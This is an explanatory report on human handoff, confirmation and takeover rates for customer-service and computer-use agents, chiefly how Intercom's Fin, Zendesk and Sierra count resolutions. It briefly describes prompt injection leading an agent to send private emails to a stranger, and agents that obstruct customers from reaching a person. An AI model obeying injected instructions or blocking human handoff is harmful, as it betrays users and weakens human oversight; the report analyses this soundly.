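# Human handoff and confirmation rates in customer-service, browser and computer-use agents

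## How people re-enter an AI agent's work: handoff, confirmation and takeover

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by issuing a refund, clicking a button or sending a message. Customer-service agents respond to people who write to or phone a business. Browser agents operate websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, and computer-use agents operate a whole computer the same way. These agents do long stretches of work unattended, but people still re-enter the work when a customer reaches a human employee, a user approves a payment, or someone takes the mouse and finishes the job. Companies that run agents can count these moments, and the counts are the nearest thing to a public record of how much agents do on their own. They are easy to misread because the moments differ in who starts them and because companies use different denominators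 to calculate rates.

### One task in each domain

Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures* shows how a business might set up Fin, the customer-service agent that Intercom sells, to handle refund requests in a support chat. Fin checks whether the order qualifies and looks up the amount. If the refund is $500 or less, Fin issues it without an employee's involvement and tells the customer to expect the money in 7 to 14 days. If it is more than $500, Fin tells the customer that the request is under review and sends an employee a request to approve or deny it, along with the amount, the order number and the customer's reason. Once the employee answers, Fin resumes the conversation.

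A business can choose the point at which a person takes over. In the damaged-item refund example in Intercom's *Fin Procedures*, Fin issues refunds below a threshold such as $100. Above it, Fin collects the details and passes the customer to a human representative, who handles the rest of the case.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how a user works with the agent built into the Chrome browser. If the user asks for a pair of running shoes, for example, the agent proposes a plan, which the user reads and clicks to start. The agent then searches, compares and fills the cart. It needs the user's permission to sign in with a saved password, and Google designed it to seek confirmation before it submits a web form. It may ask the user to take over the tab for the payment, though 9to5Google (2026) says the user has to press the buy button. The user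 can also take over at any time, do a few steps by hand and give the task back.

In the third task, which is office work, a computer-use agent is copying a customer's new address from an email into the company's database, but the form requires a postcode and the email has none. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building such agents, lets the agent pause when a required value is missing or when more than one reading is plausible. The agent emails a designated reviewer, normally the person who set the tool up, who types in the missing value or, if the agent asks for confirmation, answers yes or no. If nobody replies before the deadline, the run stops. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft warns customers not to treat it as a fail-safe, because a probabilistic model decides when to ask and may fail to ask when a person would have wanted a pause, or ask for no good reason.

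### Handoff, confirmation prompt, takeover and interruption

A handoff, which the support industry also calls an escalation, is the transfer of a customer's conversation from the AI agent to a human representative. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin hands off by default when a customer clearly asks for a person, when it detects strong frustration (though it may try to solve the problem first), or when it detects that the customer is repeating themselves without making progress. Businesses can add their own rules, such as sending every bug report to a representative.

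A confirmation prompt is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve a specific step before taking it. Developers mostly attach these prompts to consequential actions, which are steps with effects outside the agent's own workspace, such as a purchase, a sent message, a deletion or a submitted form. OpenAI promised them for orders and emails in *Introducing Operator* (2025). The $500 refund involves a very similar pause, but an employee gives the approval while the customer waits. That employee may work outside support, like the finance manager in Intercom's *Procedures* (2026) who approves a refund from Slack, the workplace chat program.

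Employee approval and handoff look alike from inside the company, but they affect the handoff rate differently. Perrott explains in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* that Fin stops for good after a handoff but resumes after an approval, so the customer sees an unbroken conversation. Intercom's system records a normal resolution if the employee answers the approval request in time, and a handoff if nobody answers. The handoff rate can therefore include a refund request that no employee reviewed and exclude an identical one that an employee did review.

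Employees can also press a button to take over a conversation from Fin. Perrott lists the result as an "assumed resolution" when this happens inside a programmed procedure. Intercom reports the same takeover as an escalation in a related feature, where an escalation rule makes Fin ask an employee for input. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the features differ, but anyone comparing two businesses' handoff rates would want to know which feature each business uses.

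For browser and computer-use agents, the corresponding events are takeover and interruption. In a takeover, the user operates the browser or computer directly for part of the task, either at the agent's request or on their own initiative. In an interruption, the user pauses or stops the agent without necessarily doing any of its work. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) made this distinction in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* after examining 22 agent systems. They also note that a system stopped midway may abort at once or finish the current step first, and either way it has to deal with what it has just done. For example, if the user presses stop a second after the agent has placed a shoe order, the order still stands.

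| Event | Who starts it | When it comes | Who the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The customer, the agent or a company rule | Before or after the agent has tried to help | A representative |
| Employee approval | The agent, under a company rule | Before the step | An employee, not always in support |
| Confirmation prompt | The agent | Before the step | The user |
| Takeover | The agent or the user | Before a step reserved for the user, or after something has gone wrong | The user |
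| Interruption | The user | While the agent is running, possibly after the harmful step | The user |

The most important distinction in the table is whether the agent or a person starts the event, because the first requires the software to detect that it needs a person and the second requires someone to be paying attention. A combined figure doesn't show which of these is failing.

Agents also stop for different reasons than people interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the reasons for both in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as classified by Claude itself. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much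 17% of the time. In another 7% of interruptions, they had received enough help to continue alone, so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an open-source browser agent. Besides correcting errors, participants stepped in to state preferences (such as a brand of toothpaste) that they had not mentioned until they saw the agent go against them, and to handle drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs that the agent could not.

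### What to divide by

A count of handoffs or prompts means little until someone divides it by an amount of work. The numerator is the number of events. The denominator may be conversations, tasks, individual actions or hours, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Take two invented browser agents, one that runs short errands and one that plans whole trips:

| | Errand agent | Trip agent |
|---|---|---|
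| Actions per task | 10 | 60 |
| Minutes per task | 5 | 20 |
| Confirmation prompts per task | 1 | 3 |
| Confirmation prompts per 100 actions | 10 | 5 |
| Confirmation prompts per hour of work | 12 | 9 |

The trip agent brings its user in three times as often per task, but half as often per action and also less often per hour. All three rates are correct. The per-task rate measures how often a user who delegates something should expect to hear back, and the other two measure how much the agent does between checks.

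The confirmation rate per action can also fall without any change in when the agent asks. If an agent asks once per purchase, and users move from ten-action tasks to forty-action tasks with one purchase each, the rate drops from 10% to 2.5% even though users still approve the same step. People tend to give agents bigger tasks as the agents improve, so a falling rate per action is weak evidence that anyone has loosened the confirmation rules.

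Numerators need the same care. Guo and colleagues define an intervention as one unbroken spell in which the human is in control, however many clicks it contains, and they build three rates on it:

- Intervention frequency is the number of such spells divided by all actions, the agent's and the human's together.
- Intervention intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
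- Handback rate is the share of spells after which the agent acts again.

If a user lets the agent take 20 steps, then takes over and finishes the task in 10, the intervention frequency is one in 30 steps, which looks like hardly any involvement. Intensity, the ratio of user steps to agent steps, is 10 to 20, or 50%. The handback rate is zero because the user never returns control to the agent.

When the researchers sorted participants by behaviour, a "takeover" group stepped in seldom and late but then tended to keep control, while a "hands-on" group stepped in often and kept swapping control with the agent. In the data used for each group's model, 11 of the takeover group's 131 steps were interventions (about 8%), compared with 37 of the hands-on group's 296 (about 12%). The hands-on users therefore intervened more often, but judging by handback rate, the takeover users more often ended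 the agent's part in the job. With 20 participants, the groups illustrate these behaviours more than they estimate their frequency in the population. The absolute intervention levels are also uncertain, because the per-task averages imply roughly 500 human steps across the 400 tasks, whereas the stated total is 1,476.

Companies report their own figures in units that suit their products. Intercom defines its escalation rate as the percentage of all Fin conversations that ended in an escalation. Anthropic measures automatic approval per session, interruptions per turn (one stretch of work between a user's messages) and human involvement per tool call (a single use of a tool). It adds that sampling by tool call gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per tool call requires knowing how many calls a conversation contains, which companies rarely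 publish.

### Why the rates matter

A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong sentence, which the reader can ignore. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that in live software the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. A person who sees the step before it happens can stop it. Handoff and confirmation rates roughly indicate how much agents do without such a person.

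Willison (2026) names two dangers in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. One is an accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The other, which worries Willison more, is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or file it will read. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user, for example by sending private emails to a stranger.

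Some products give people little chance to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four agents that run autonomously. Two of the five browser agents offered no easy way to steer a task once it had begun, and browser agents that required approval did so only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. The review relied on documentation, not tests, so some agents may have stop controls that their documentation doesn't mention.

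A low intervention rate does not prove that nobody was watching. Anthropic argues that oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving every action. A user who watches an entire purchase and sees nothing wrong records zero interventions, as does a user who is away. The count may also fall because the agent improved, because the company removed a confirmation prompt, or because automated review, in which a second AI model approves or blocks an action, replaced human review.

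That last change has already happened in programming, where Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Evidence from coding cannot settle whether customer-service, browser and computer-use agents are also moving toward less human involvement. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers in early 2026, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Programmers can also test code before they release it, but there is no comparable trial run for an email to a customer. Anthropic expects that in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may reduce their involvement more slowly or in a different way. Showing a trend in these other domains would require published figures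 for the same rate, over the same denominator and for the same kind of task, at two different dates.

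## What a customer-service handoff rate counts

A 60% resolution rate does not mean that the other 40% of customers reached a representative. Some of them gave up, and others never answered the AI agent's last question. The industry uses four rates to describe how conversations end:

- The handoff rate is the number of handoffs divided by the conversations in which the AI agent took part.
- The resolution rate is the share of conversations that the seller counts as solved by the AI agent without a representative, under a stated rule for "solved".
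- The containment rate is the share of conversations that never reach a representative, whether or not the agent solved the problem.
- The deflection rate has no settled meaning. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide for buyers, describes it as the share of conversations diverted away from representatives, which is close to containment.

If every conversation ends with a solution, a handoff or a customer who leaves with neither, the three shares add up to 100%. The containment rate is then 100% minus the handoff rate, and the resolution rate is the containment rate minus the share of customers who left with neither. These formulas hold only if all the rates use the same denominator, and often they don't. People in the industry also mix up the terms. A customer quoted in Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* speaks of an "automation rate or what we like to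 call deflection rate", although Intercom calculates the two differently.

### Intercom's rule for Fin

Intercom renamed itself Fin, after its agent, in May 2026, according to BTW Media, and kept "Intercom" as the name of its customer-service software. According to Fin's pricing page, a conversation counts as resolved if, after the agent's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). Twenty-four hours of silence counts as leaving. The agent's last message must be an actual answer, not a greeting or a clarifying question that the customer ignores.

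Together with the definitions in Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the rule sorts conversations like this:

| What happens | Intercom's classification | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer replies "that helped" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer is silent for 24 hours after an answer | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer ignores a clarifying question | Abandoned | None |
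| The customer asks for a person after an answer | Escalation | None |
| The customer asks for a person before asking a question | "Constrained", so outside the resolution rate | None |
| A company-wide rule transfers the customer | Escalation, or "constrained" if Fin had no chance to answer | None |
| A programmed procedure ends in a planned transfer | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the resolution | Cancelled |
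| Routing sends the customer straight to a representative | Part of total conversations only | None |

If a customer comes back the next day in the same conversation, the resolution no longer counts. If they start a new conversation, the published rule doesn't deduct the resolution, and the return shows up only in a separate recontact rate. Intercom calculates that rate by dividing returns by all conversations, which makes it look small. If 25 of 1,000 conversations come from customers whose last problem Intercom had counted as resolved within the previous 24 hours, the recontact rate is 2.5%. If there were 250 resolutions, that is one return for every ten resolutions.

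The "constrained" category is recent. Until July 2026, the denominator of the resolution rate was every conversation in which Fin was active. Sher explains in *Update to Fin performance metrics* that Intercom now excludes conversations in which Fin never had an opportunity to answer, and that this will raise resolution rates. The escalation rate has the same new denominator. If a customer's first message is "let me talk to someone", or a business has told Fin to hand off every billing question, the escalation rate no longer includes the transfer, even though it is clearly a handoff.

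There is a reasonable case for the change, since a manager learns little about how well Fin answers questions from conversations in which it couldn't try. BTW Media makes this point and adds that a rate over all new conversations is more useful for planning staff. Intercom also publishes a formula for such a rate, the automation rate, which is resolved conversations divided by all conversations. Anyone comparing Fin's resolution rate before and after July 2026 has to check which denominator each figure uses.

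### How Zendesk and Sierra count

Zendesk, which sells a competing agent, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If it did, Zendesk counts the conversation as a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Zendesk doesn't charge for a "contained resolution", where the conversation fails the check but the customer never asked for more help, or for an "assisted escalation", where a representative has to finish the conversation.

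Intercom can thus charge when a customer simply stops replying, whereas Zendesk also requires its model to judge the conversation resolved. Zendesk's headline figure, the automated resolution rate, also counted only these verified resolutions until 18 May 2026. Zendesk then added contained resolutions to the numerator and kept the denominator (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026), so conversations that failed the model's check now raise the rate. A month earlier, Candace Marshall, a Zendesk vice president, had criticised other sellers for counting "conversations that end, but don't solve anything" as resolved. Buyers can still work out the stricter rate because Zendesk's dashboard shows verified and contained resolutions separately.

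Sierra has no general rule for what counts as an outcome. It says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that it agrees the criteria for each outcome with the buyer in advance, and that it doesn't charge for unresolved or escalated conversations "in most cases". An outcome may be a solved problem, an averted cancellation or an extra sale. Agreed terms may suit each buyer better than a standard rule would, but readers can't compare two Sierra customers' resolution rates without seeing both contracts.

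### One thousand conversations, many rates

Sher illustrates the new denominator with a company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The following breakdown keeps those totals and invents the rest:

| How the conversation went | Number |
|---|---|
| Routing sent the customer straight to a representative | 250 |
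| Fin took part but had to transfer the customer before answering | 250 |
| Fin answered and the customer confirmed that it helped | 80 |
| Fin answered and the customer said nothing more | 170 |
| Fin answered and the customer asked for a person | 150 |
| Fin completed a procedure that ends with a representative | 40 |
| Fin asked a clarifying question before answering and the customer left | 40 |
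| Fin answered, the customer said it didn't help, and then left | 20 |

Intercom's deflection rate includes the last two groups as well as the resolutions, because nobody in them reached a person. The company could truthfully report any of these figures:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | 310 ÷ 500 | 62% |
| Resolution rate, new denominator | 250 ÷ 500 | 50% |
| Resolution rate, old denominator | 250 ÷ 750 | 33% |
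| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Confirmed resolutions only | 80 ÷ 500 | 16% |
| Escalation rate | 150 ÷ 500 | 30% |
| Containment rate, wherever Fin took part | 310 ÷ 750 | 41% |
| Handoff rate, wherever Fin took part | 440 ÷ 750 | 59% |

The escalation rate is about half the handoff rate because it omits the 250 customers Fin transferred before answering and the 40 planned transfers, which Intercom records separately as procedure handoffs. On the old denominator, 67% of conversations were unresolved and 59% were handoffs. The difference is the 60 customers who left without a resolution or a handoff. Including the customers Fin never dealt with, 690 of the 1,000 reached a representative, a total that can't be inferred from the 50% resolution rate or the 30% escalation rate.

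Zendesk's old and new formulas would give two more rates for the same service. Suppose Zendesk's model approves 180 of the 250 conversations that Intercom counts as resolved, and Zendesk classifies the conversations of the 60 customers who left as "unassisted", a category for conversations without meaningful automation. The old formula then gives 180 ÷ 750, or 24%, and the new one gives 250 ÷ 750, or 33%.

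### Customers who give up, and customers who can't get through

When a frustrated customer closes the window, Intercom can count the conversation with Fin in three ways. If Fin's last message was an answer and the customer didn't reply, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it, as its pricing page states. If the customer first typed "that's wrong" and Fin did not escalate, the conversation counts as unresolved but still deflected. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, the conversation counts as abandoned. The customer's experience may be equally bad in all three cases. Fin's guide for buyers nevertheless claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions", and it advises buyers to ask other sellers whether they treat inactivity timeouts as resolutions.

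An AI agent that makes it hard to reach a person will look better on nearly every rate. Suppose 50 of the 150 customers in the example who asked for a person had not found out how to, and had left without replying to Fin's answer. The resolution rate would rise from 50% to 60% and the escalation rate would fall from 30% to 20%, even though those 50 customers would be worse off.

Intercom's rules contain a small version of this problem. A business can have Fin collect information before it transfers anyone. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, if a customer asks for a person, is asked for details first and stops replying, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it, yet Sher also writes there that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a person. Zendesk's messaging agents can record "Escalation failed" when a transfer doesn't go through,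 as listed in Zendesk's *What are the conversation statuses for AI agents Advanced*, but no label can help customers who never found out how to ask for a transfer.

### Correct handoffs and hidden approvals

Some handoffs are what the business wants. A bank might require a representative to deal with every suspected fraud, so an agent that transfers all of them is doing its job. Intercom changed its pricing unit from resolutions to "outcomes" partly for this reason, and its *Understanding Fin outcomes* describes a planned handoff with context as a valuable result. How Intercom records the transfer depends on where the business wrote the instruction. If the instruction is in a procedure, the transfer counts as a procedure handoff and costs $0.99. If it is a company-wide escalation rule, the transfer is free, and it is left out of the resolution rate if Fin hasn't had a chance to answer. BTW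 Media points out that a lower resolution rate can be healthy if the agent passes on risky cases early. A handoff rate is therefore a poor measure of failure unless someone separates the required transfers from the rest.

Approvals in the background cause the opposite problem, because an employee does part of the work without a handoff. Intercom defines its automation rate as the share of conversations that Fin resolves without an employee needing to step in. But Dawn P's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* explains that a resolution is credited to whoever sends the reply that resolves the conversation. If an employee approves Fin's draft, or supplies the answer for Fin to pass on, the resolution still counts as Fin's. Fin also sends a draft if the time limit for reviewing it runs out, and Intercom counts that the same way, so the figures don't show whether anyone checked the reply.

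Counting employees' approvals separately would fix this, but Perrott notes that the reporting data for the version of the feature that sends requests to an outside system covers emails and not chats. The handoff rate is best read as a minimum for human involvement in customer service, since it may leave out a good deal of the work people do.

### Who gains from the count

The company in the example would owe Intercom for 290 outcomes, or $287.10 at the standard price. Of this, $168.30 would come from customers who said nothing, and $39.60 from conversations that ended with a representative. Intercom writes the rule that determines the bill, and it has another interest in a high rate. Faughnan's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* sets out an offer to pay $1 million to certain customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month if Fin's resolution rate stays below 65%.

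The sellers reply that charging for results puts the risk on them. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says the company loses revenue when Fin performs badly. Its vice president of engineering, Dave Lynch, says customers can review what Fin resolved and judge the value themselves. Sierra adds that sellers who charge per employee account lose money when their AI works well. These are good arguments against the older pricing models, but they leave open who decides what counts as a result. O'Reilly acknowledges that Intercom relies on "basic rules" to judge whether a resolution succeeded.

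The customer who posted *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* on Intercom's forum (bosbeest, 2025) works for a company that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums, where a breakdown means a queue of annoyed visitors. When Fin gave someone useless instructions, the company's staff stepped in at once, before the person had asked for a human, and Intercom charged for a resolution. According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule this way so that businesses couldn't avoid charges by stepping in after every correct answer. Buyers therefore also have an interest in what gets counted. Another forum member suggested letting buyers cancel such charges and investigating accounts that did so unusually often.

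In May 2025 Intercom announced that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, then withdrew the statement, saying it had described the billing wrongly. In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reported checking four weeks of conversations by hand. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom counted 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post says 12.5%). The example shows that the rule can more than double a resolution rate, but not how often assumed resolutions are wrong elsewhere, because it is one dissatisfied customer's assessment of a small sample from a business where staff step in unusually fast.

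Buyers can contest the count. Intercom's staff invited bosbeest to send in examples, and Sher explains where to open the conversation behind each charge. Zendesk has listed the ticket behind each counted resolution since March 2026. A later commenter in bosbeest's thread, who had built a tool for such audits, recommends exporting a month of conversations and counting the "resolved" ones in which an employee replied after Fin's last answer. The commenter also recommends checking that reopened conversations were removed from the bill.

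Such checks work when the transcript contains evidence of failure, like a correction from staff. They can't do much when the customer stops replying, because a satisfied customer and one who has given up may leave identical transcripts. Winning a billing dispute doesn't necessarily correct the published rate. Bosbeest knew of no way to remove a conversation's "resolved" label in the reports.

### Transfers in benchmarks

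Test designers avoid the problem of silence by deciding in advance how each conversation should end. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) have a language model play the customer of a shop or an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for changing a database of orders or bookings. Under the policy, it should transfer the customer to a person if and only if it cannot handle the request itself.

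The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up as it would have after correct handling. An agent that transfers a customer whose order it should have exchanged will fail, because the exchange never took place. But when the agent should transfer the customer without changing the database, an agent that only refuses the request can also pass, because the database is the same either way. The test is therefore better at detecting needless handoffs than missing ones.

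## Customer-service handoff rates from 2023 to 2026

Intercom reports that Fin resolved 23% of customer questions when it launched in 2023 and 76% by May 2026. These figures may not be comparable, because Intercom has been inconsistent about which customers the average covers and changed the denominator in 2026. If both figures use the same denominator, Fin's handoff rate can't have been much above 77% in 2023 or 24% in 2026, and it was probably lower, since some customers leave without a resolution or a handoff.

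### Fin's average resolution rate

The 2023 figure comes from Intercom's *Meet Fin 2*, the transcript of a presentation given about 18 months after Fin's first release. In it, Paul Adams, the chief product officer, recalled that the first version resolved 23% "out of the box" and announced a resolution rate of 51% for the second. Between the two releases, in early 2024, Intercom's *Fin, the breakthrough AI agent for customer service, keeps getting better* reported an average of 41%. Intercom's website showed 54% in April 2025.

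The 67% figure that other publications repeat comes from Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes*, which chief technology officer Darragh Curran published on 12 March 2026. Intercom was advertising 76% by 19 May, and the same figure was on Fin's website in mid-November.

| Date | Average | Customers covered | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 23% | New users | Probably all conversations with Fin | Intercom, looking back |
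| Early 2024 | 41% | "Thousands" of customers | Probably all conversations with Fin | Intercom |
| Autumn 2024 | 51% | All customers, but also new users | Probably all conversations with Fin | Intercom |
| April 2025 | 54% | Not stated | Probably all conversations with Fin | Intercom |
| 12 March 2026 | 67% | More than 7,000 teams | Probably all conversations with Fin | Intercom |
| 19 May 2026 | 76% | New users | Not stated | Intercom |
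| 15 November 2026 | 76% | More than 12,000 customers | Not stated | Fin |

For the figures taken from websites, the dates show when the number was on display, which may be some time after Intercom calculated it.

Curran wrote that the average had risen every month, and Fin's guide for buyers puts the gain at about one percentage point a month over 24 months. That is a fair long-run average, if slightly low, but the published figures rose much less evenly. They rose 3 points in about six months after the Fin 2 launch, then 9 points in ten weeks in the spring of 2026, and then not at all for six months. Fin was still claiming a monthly rise of 1% in November, by which time the average should have been around 82%.

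The launch of Fin 2 made little difference to the average. Smart Customer Service's *Intercom Releases Fin 2 AI Agent* reported that the first version was already resolving 50% of requests when Fin 2 came out.

### The jump in spring 2026

A new model explains at least part of the jump from 67% to 76%. In Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), chief executive Eoghan McCabe reported that nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails had run on Apex, a model Intercom trained in-house, since mid-March. One large gaming customer went from 68% to 75% overnight, and McCabe said he had never seen a single improvement produce a bigger jump. The same seven-point gain for every customer, plus two months of the usual one-point rise, would have brought the average to 76%, but McCabe gave no average gain and presumably picked this customer because its result was so good.

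The change of denominator is another possible cause, although it came a month after the 76% appeared. On 25 June, Intercom began to leave out conversations that Fin had no opportunity to answer. Sher notes that data for the new measure go back to October 2025, so Intercom could have used it internally by May.

Neither explanation accounts for the unchanged figure in November. Most likely nobody had updated it. If the 76% in May used the old denominator, recalculating with the new one should have given a higher figure, unless Fin had got worse. Fin's website suggests that Fin had improved, reporting 8.6% more confirmed resolutions with the second version of Apex than with the first. The website also gives 2 million resolutions a week, about what McCabe reported in March, although Fin had gained thousands of customers since then.

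The automation rate, which is resolutions divided by all conversations, would avoid the problem because the new rule doesn't change it. Fin has published it for the ten best customers in each of 15 industries. In May 2026 they averaged an 85% resolution rate and a 78% automation rate. These roughly 150 businesses were chosen from more than 8,000 for their high rates, so their averages are weak evidence of a typical customer's rates.

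The results for Fin's best customers also seem hard to reconcile with the supposed average of 76% for all customers. In the six industries for which Fin lists results, the ten best customers have resolution rates between 90% and 98%. If all 15 industries count equally, the best customers in the other nine must average about 80%, only a few points above the average for all customers. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Fin calculated the two figures differently.

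### New users, all users and different users

Adams described the 51% in two ways, as the average across Intercom's "entire customer base" and as what customers get in their first days or weeks. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* repeats both descriptions, but Anthropic isn't an independent source, because it supplied the model behind Fin and uses Fin for its own support. The 76% has the same ambiguity. Fin's *Resolution Rate* calls it an average across all customers, while Intercom calls it an "out of the box" rate.

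The two descriptions conflict unless businesses gain nothing, on average, from months of improving their help articles and instructions. Fin's guide for buyers indicates that they do gain, giving typical rates for an AI agent of 20% to 45% in the first two months and 60% to 75% in the second half of the first year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives Fin's average as 56% within 30 days of deployment. A first-month rate belongs in a separate series from an average over customers who have used Fin for years. Since the 23% in 2023 was a starting rate, some of the rise to 41% may have come from businesses learning to use Fin.

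An average over all customers still doesn't follow the same businesses from year to year. Businesses with poor results have a reason to cancel, and when they do, their low rates drop out of the average. Fin's work has also changed, since it couldn't yet hold conversations by email in early 2024 and now also answers the phone. The average could therefore have risen without results improving at any business, or it could understate an improvement because Fin took on harder questions, as Curran says it did.

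The average resolution rate also depends on whether businesses are weighted equally or by their number of conversations. Suppose nine businesses have 100 conversations each and resolve 80%, while a tenth has 10,000 and resolves 50%. The average across businesses is 77%, but only 52% of all conversations are resolved. Intercom reports an average "across customers" without explaining the weighting. The share of people who still reach a representative depends on the rate across all conversations.

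Despite these caveats, the rise appears to be real, though its exact size can't be read from the table. At the Fin 2 launch, Adams also complained that competitors advertised cherry-picked results, and presented a chart of every customer's rate. Many businesses were between 20% and 60%, and the best was at about 86%. That spread would be hard to reconcile with an average that had stayed at 23%.

### How Fin came to hand off less

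Some of the early gain came from changing when Fin hands off. When a customer asked something vague, the first version passed the conversation to a representative. By early 2024 Fin asked a clarifying question instead, and it could combine several sources in one answer. Intercom reported that answers from several sources raised resolution rates in the trial by an average of 10 points.

Adams reports that Intercom ran more than 120 A/B tests over the following months, giving different customers different versions of the software. Many changes raised both the resolution rate and the rate of made-up answers, because an agent that attempts harder questions gets more of them wrong. Intercom accepted a change only if the error rate stayed level or fell. Another seller might not require this, and its resolution rate wouldn't reveal the errors if customers believed the wrong answers.

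Later gains depended more on letting Fin take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing an address. According to Fin's guide, agents that only answer questions level off at resolution rates of roughly 40% to 50%, because many customers need such actions. Pedro Tabacof, a machine-learning scientist at Intercom, predicted in Anthropic's case study that handling this work would raise the average from 50% to "potentially 80 or 90%". If that is what happened, a resolution can now include a refund that no person reviewed, whereas in 2023 it mostly saved a person from typing an answer.

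Businesses also choose to have a person confirm some requests. Curran gives the examples of subscription changes, billing problems and disputed transactions, where Fin may do the preparation and then hand off because the business's policy requires confirmation. Intercom now charges for these planned handoffs too, so it has less reason to discourage them than when it charged only for resolutions.

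Every figure in the table comes from Fin, which still has good reasons to advertise a high average. Salesforce (2026), the business-software company, agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion and praised its "industry-leading resolution rates" in the announcement.

### Companies that report on their own support

Tracking a single company's support desk avoids the problem of changing customers. Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that the company first introduced Fin to a subset of its own customers, with a resolution rate of just over 25%. Three years later, Fin resolved more than 81% of all Intercom's support conversations. The 81% figure seems to include conversations that Fin never joined. If so, it is the stricter measure, and a like-for-like comparison might show a larger rise.

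Few businesses would match Intercom's rate. The company set out to become its own "best reference customer" and reorganised the department around Fin, with one employee managing the help articles and another designing the conversations, including the handoff to a person. Intercom estimates that it would otherwise have needed at least 100 more support staff. But demand more than quadrupled over the period, so the number of conversations left for people fell far less than their share did.

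Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, produced the best-known early figure. It announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time representatives (reprinted in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat enquiries and the same customer satisfaction as with human representatives.

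The two-thirds figure is the share of chats that the assistant took part in or handled, not the share it resolved. The announcement doesn't state how many of those customers went on to speak to a representative, and the figure excludes customers who phoned. The drop in repeat enquiries is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, because customers who give up without a solution tend to come back.

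Klarna's later figures measure cost and workload, and can't be converted into a handoff rate. Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna's customer-service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025. According to CXM (2025), by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 representatives and had saved about $60 million. The number of representatives replaced grows when Klarna gets more customers, even if the assistant hands off the same share of chats. The cost per transaction can fall because customers have fewer problems or because wages are lower.

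Salesforce announced in February 2025 that the agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 requests, resolving 84% and passing 2% to people. The remaining 14%, about seven times as many as were passed to people, evidently ended without a resolution or a handoff. The handoff rate alone therefore makes the service look much better than it was.

Airbnb reported in 2025 that its support agent had reduced the number of users who needed a human by 15%, and in February 2026 that the agent was resolving about a third of issues in North America. The first figure is relative to the number of users who previously needed a human, while the second is a share of all issues, so the two don't show that the agent's resolution rate doubled. If half of Airbnb's users had needed a human before the agent arrived, a 15% reduction would equal 7.5% of all users.

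### Reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna is also the usual example of a company that relied too heavily on AI. According to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), Klarna laid off staff and paused hiring in 2024, then returned to human customer service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said it had "overpivoted" to AI.

Klarna ended its hiring freeze and gave up the idea that it could largely do without people in support. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a new arrangement in which people serve customers who want or pay for more attention, and the assistant still handles easy questions. Klarna recruits some of its new representatives from among its own customers, who log in when demand is high. By Klarna's measure, the assistant's workload still grew, from the equivalent of 700 representatives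 to 853.

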